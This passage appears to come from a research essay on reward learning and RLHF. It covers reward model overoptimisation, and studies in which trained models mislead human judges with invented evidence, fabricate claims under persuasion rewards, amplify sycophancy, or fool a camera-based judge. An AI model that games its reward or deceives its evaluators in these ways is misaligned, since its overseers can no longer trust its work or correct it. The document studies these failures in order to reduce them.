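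The courier has less reason to ask as it becomes more confident. If it is 99% sure that the right road is worth −4, the answer is worth only 0.04 per trip, and a small penalty for asking outweighs that. A courier that has inferred too much from its demonstrator's habits could therefore stop asking while it is still wrong. Even an uncertain courier can have an incentive to rig the process. If it can choose between dispatchers, it may pick the one whose answer leads to a reward that is easier to earn.

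### How far to trust a reward model

An agent can exploit mistakes in a learned reward model without interfering with how the model is learned, as the Atari agents did with frozen reward models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reported the first careful measurements of this in language models. The researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the human judge. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices, and then optimised a language model's answers against those smaller models.

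As optimisation continued, the judge's score first rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the score followed these formulas:

- **Picking the best of n answers:** d(α − βd)
- **Reinforcement learning:** d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, the first formula gives a score that peaks at 1 when d = 2 and falls back to 0 when d = 4. The researchers chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

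Gao and colleagues attribute part of the problem to noise, because picking the highest-scoring answer favours answers that the reward model happens to overrate. Noise alone would reduce the gain but not reverse it. They think the reversal comes mainly from answers unlike any in the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may learn to reward length without limit.

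Methods without a separate reward model are also prone to overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the formula describing overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits methods such as DPO, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality. Correcting for length didn't solve the problem and may have made it worse.

More comparisons help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a judge with 70 billion parameters and trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. They tested each one by letting it choose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new questions. Their theory and experiments suggest that the achievable gain grows roughly as

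√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that training allows. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 roughly doubles log M. By this rule, 500 times as much data justifies only about twice the divergence, and the gain grows by about 40%.

The exact curve is less certain than the slowdown. For the smallest reward model, growth proportional to log M fitted almost as well as growth proportional to the square root of log M. The theory also assumes that people choose the comparisons in advance, without knowing which answers will matter, so it doesn't limit what a learner can gain by asking people about its own latest answers.

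Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit of such fresh labels. Splitting the same amount of reinforcement learning into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, should add βd log k to the final score. Going from one round to two would then help as much as going from two to four. These diminishing returns are consistent with *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, where the improvement levelled off after three rounds. In the same experiments, reward models worked better when trained on the comparisons from all rounds together, and a policy damaged by early overoptimisation often failed to recover unless training restarted from the original model.

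### Mistakes that fresh labels repeat

In all these experiments, the judge's opinion is correct by definition. Fresh labels can fix a reward model that disagrees with the judge, but they can't fix a mistake that the judge shares. If the courier's reward model overrates a long detour, the dispatcher can look at the trip and mark it down. But a dispatcher who sees only delivery times will favour the shortcut through the garden in every new label.

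*AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a real case in which people watched a robot through a single camera and judged whether it was grasping an object. The robot learned to hold its claw between the camera and the object, which only made it look as if it was grasping the object. More labels based on the same camera view would have rewarded the same trick. The researchers solved the problem by adding visual cues that helped people judge depth.

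Shah also warns that people may be unable to judge what a very capable AI system does, though he is fairly optimistic about this. He argues that if the remaining questions about the goal are too hard for people, the simpler parts are probably settled already, which is probably enough to avoid an existential catastrophe. He also expects AI tools to help people judge.

However, people's judgement can fail on much more ordinary questions. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models with 7 billion parameters to answer questions about long texts and to write programs. They gave 35 people three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students ten minutes to judge each program. The table shows how often these judges approved incorrect work.

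| Task | Reward used in training | Wrong work approved before training | Wrong work approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a text | Model of people's judgements on this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions about a text | Model of general chat preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the work was barely more accurate. The trained models gave more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence for wrong answers. Their programs were harder to read and often passed the students' tests, even when they failed more of the full test set. The students spent slightly longer on these programs and still made more mistakes.

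The reward for programming was a stand-in for human judgement, and people with more time might have judged better. Still, the approval rates show that people would have approved about two-thirds of the wrong answers from the model trained on questions about texts, so a fresh round of their labels would have reinforced many of its errors. Rewarding answers that were actually correct made the models more accurate and much less misleading, which suggests that the imperfect reward caused most of the problem.

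Rewarding a model for persuasion can lead it to invent more claims. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai et al., 2026) trained models to play prosecutors in historical criminal trials. Apart from a small bonus for using the right format, the reward was the change in a juror's belief that the defendant was guilty. After 100 training steps against a juror whose belief started at 10%, a model with 4 billion parameters raised that belief by an average of 86 percentage points, up from 49 before training. The number of invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The trained models also invented more claims in two settings they hadn't trained on, selling a house and giving nutrition advice.

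The juror was another language model, so these numbers don't measure how easily people are fooled. Rewarding persuasion alone is also an extreme case, because most feedback is supposed to track quality. But not all the false claims were deliberate. The models got worse at recognising them as training went on, so a penalty for deliberate lies would miss some.

The experiment also gives some support to Shah's hope for better tools. The same language model that played the juror could find invented claims when the researchers used it as an auditor. The best results came from combining guidance about acceptable arguments with penalties for misleading ones, and a few honest demonstrations also helped. Training the prosecutors to detect fabrications didn't reliably make them more honest.

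### How a shared bias grows

Training can amplify a mistake even if only some labellers make it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) studies models that agree with a user's false belief, and proves that optimisation increases this behaviour if and only if agreement is positively correlated with exp(b × reward) across the starting model's answers, where b is the strength of optimisation.

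Suppose that before training, a model agrees with a user's false belief 30% of the time, and that the reward is 1 for agreeing and 0 for correcting the user. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, labellers then prefer the agreeable answer in 73% of comparisons. After training with b = 1, the model agrees 54% of the time. With b = 3, it agrees 90% of the time, which is more often than the labellers preferred agreement. Collecting more labels from the same people would only give a more precise estimate of their bias.

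Shapira and colleagues subtract just enough reward from agreeable answers to keep training from increasing agreement. This works only if someone knows about the bias and can detect agreement. If the starting model almost never agrees with false beliefs, training has little to amplify.

Another option is to measure the judge's mistakes against known answers, as *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) does for an automatic judge that decides whether an agent completed a computer task. Approving a failed attempt is especially harmful because it rewards the wrong behaviour, whereas rejecting a success mostly slows learning. The method adjusts the rewards using the judge's error rates on each operating system. But these average rates can become inaccurate if the agent finds a kind of failure that the judge always approves.

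*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes telling the model about the evaluator's weaknesses during training, so that it learns to associate the flawed behaviour with that evaluator. When people later use the model, they describe an ideal evaluator instead. The method depends on knowing the weaknesses well enough to describe them.

### People who don't know what they want

Third, Shah warns that people may not know their own goal, unlike the driver bound for Los Angeles. While people are still working out what they want, an AI system can influence what they decide, so Shah thinks designers also have to manage how people form their views. He doesn't offer a complete way to do so.

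*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested how firmly people hold the preferences they report. Fifty participants compared pairs of AI answers and chose the better one in each pair. In 200 cases, the next page showed them the answer they had rejected, described it as their choice, and asked them to justify it. They failed to notice 91% of these swaps. One participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the accuracy of the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet.

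This suggests that many of these preferences were weak enough to change with the way a question is presented. It doesn't prove that the original choices were meaningless, because participants may have forgotten the wording or trusted the website. Ordinary labelling also doesn't swap people's answers.

Replacing people with AI judges isn't a simple solution. Nine of the fifteen language models that Wu tested almost always noticed when someone attributed the wrong choice to them. But when pressed to change a choice, the typical model gave in about 91% of the time.

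Ordinary checks may also miss bad labels. When Wu reversed 10% of the labels in a training set, a reward model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. Reversing half the labels left them with no information, and using the reward model to choose among 64 answers was then no better than choosing at random. Yet the reward model's own scores kept rising as it chose from more answers, so a developer watching only those scores would have thought the answers were improving.

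### The case for a separate reward

Some of these problems would be easier to find if people could examine the reward separately from the agent. *Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malomgré and Simoens, 2026) proposes learning a reward from expert data without training an agent. People could then inspect the reward, correct one part of it and reuse it for other agents. If something went wrong, they could check whether the reward was wrong or the agent had pursued a good reward badly. In DPO, by contrast, what the model has learned about preferences is spread through the same parameters as its other abilities.

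Their proposal also includes a repair cycle in which automated attackers search for behaviour that the reward wrongly favours, experts review the most important cases, and tests check that each repair hasn't caused new problems. Searching for flaws before an agent exploits them resembles ReQueST's use of imagined behaviour.

The paper doesn't compare this approach with other methods, including learning the reward and policy together. Its only illustration is a toy three-dimensional world where the reward wrongly favours a region far from the expert data and a repair corrects this.

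The Atari results are mixed evidence for the proposal, since some frozen reward models failed with a new agent and others didn't. Malomgré and Simoens intend to repair their reward rather than leave it frozen, and the repairs can draw on how agents behave in tests and in use. That makes the process partly closed-loop again, even though the reward remains a separate object.

If people set the reward before the agent starts and leave it unchanged, the agent can't rig it, but nobody closes the loopholes the agent finds. Revising the reward in response to the agent's behaviour can close those loopholes, but may also give the agent influence over the revisions. Keeping the reward separate makes each change easier to see, which could help people notice such influence.

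Inspection can also miss errors in a reward. In the earlier bridge example, the error was not visible in the shaped reward's values. To find it, an inspector would have to ask what happens if the bridge road becomes a dead end.

### When one trial can do lasting harm

Fixed data have a further advantage when mistakes are irreversible. Most guarantees for exploration limit the total or average loss, which makes sense if the learner can recover from a bad trial and use what it learned. But a disastrous trial may make recovery impossible, and the people harmed do not benefit from what the learner learns.

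Suppose a new road gives a reward of 10 per trip, but its bridge may be too weak. If it is, the first crossing will destroy the bridge and injure people, for a reward of −1,000,000. With a discount factor of 0.99, the total reward is 600 for always going left and 1,000 for always taking the new road if the bridge holds. The possible gain is 400, so trying the bridge is worthwhile only if the chance of disaster is below about 0.04%.

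The courier can't learn from its own trials whether the risk is that low, because the first crossing does the damage. Even if similar bridges elsewhere had the same risk, it would need data on about 7,500 safe first crossings to be 95% confident that the chance of disaster is below 0.04%. An engineer's inspection or a record of lorries that have already crossed this bridge would be much more informative.

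Demonstrations can provide such a record because they show roads that someone has already survived, though these may not include the best road. Malomgré and Simoens describe an earlier model of theirs that uses unlabelled data to steer exploration towards familiar behaviour. This could reduce the risk of disaster, but it would also discourage the courier from trying a better, unfamiliar road. A simulator allows wider exploration but, like ReQueST's imagined runs, it has to represent the danger correctly.
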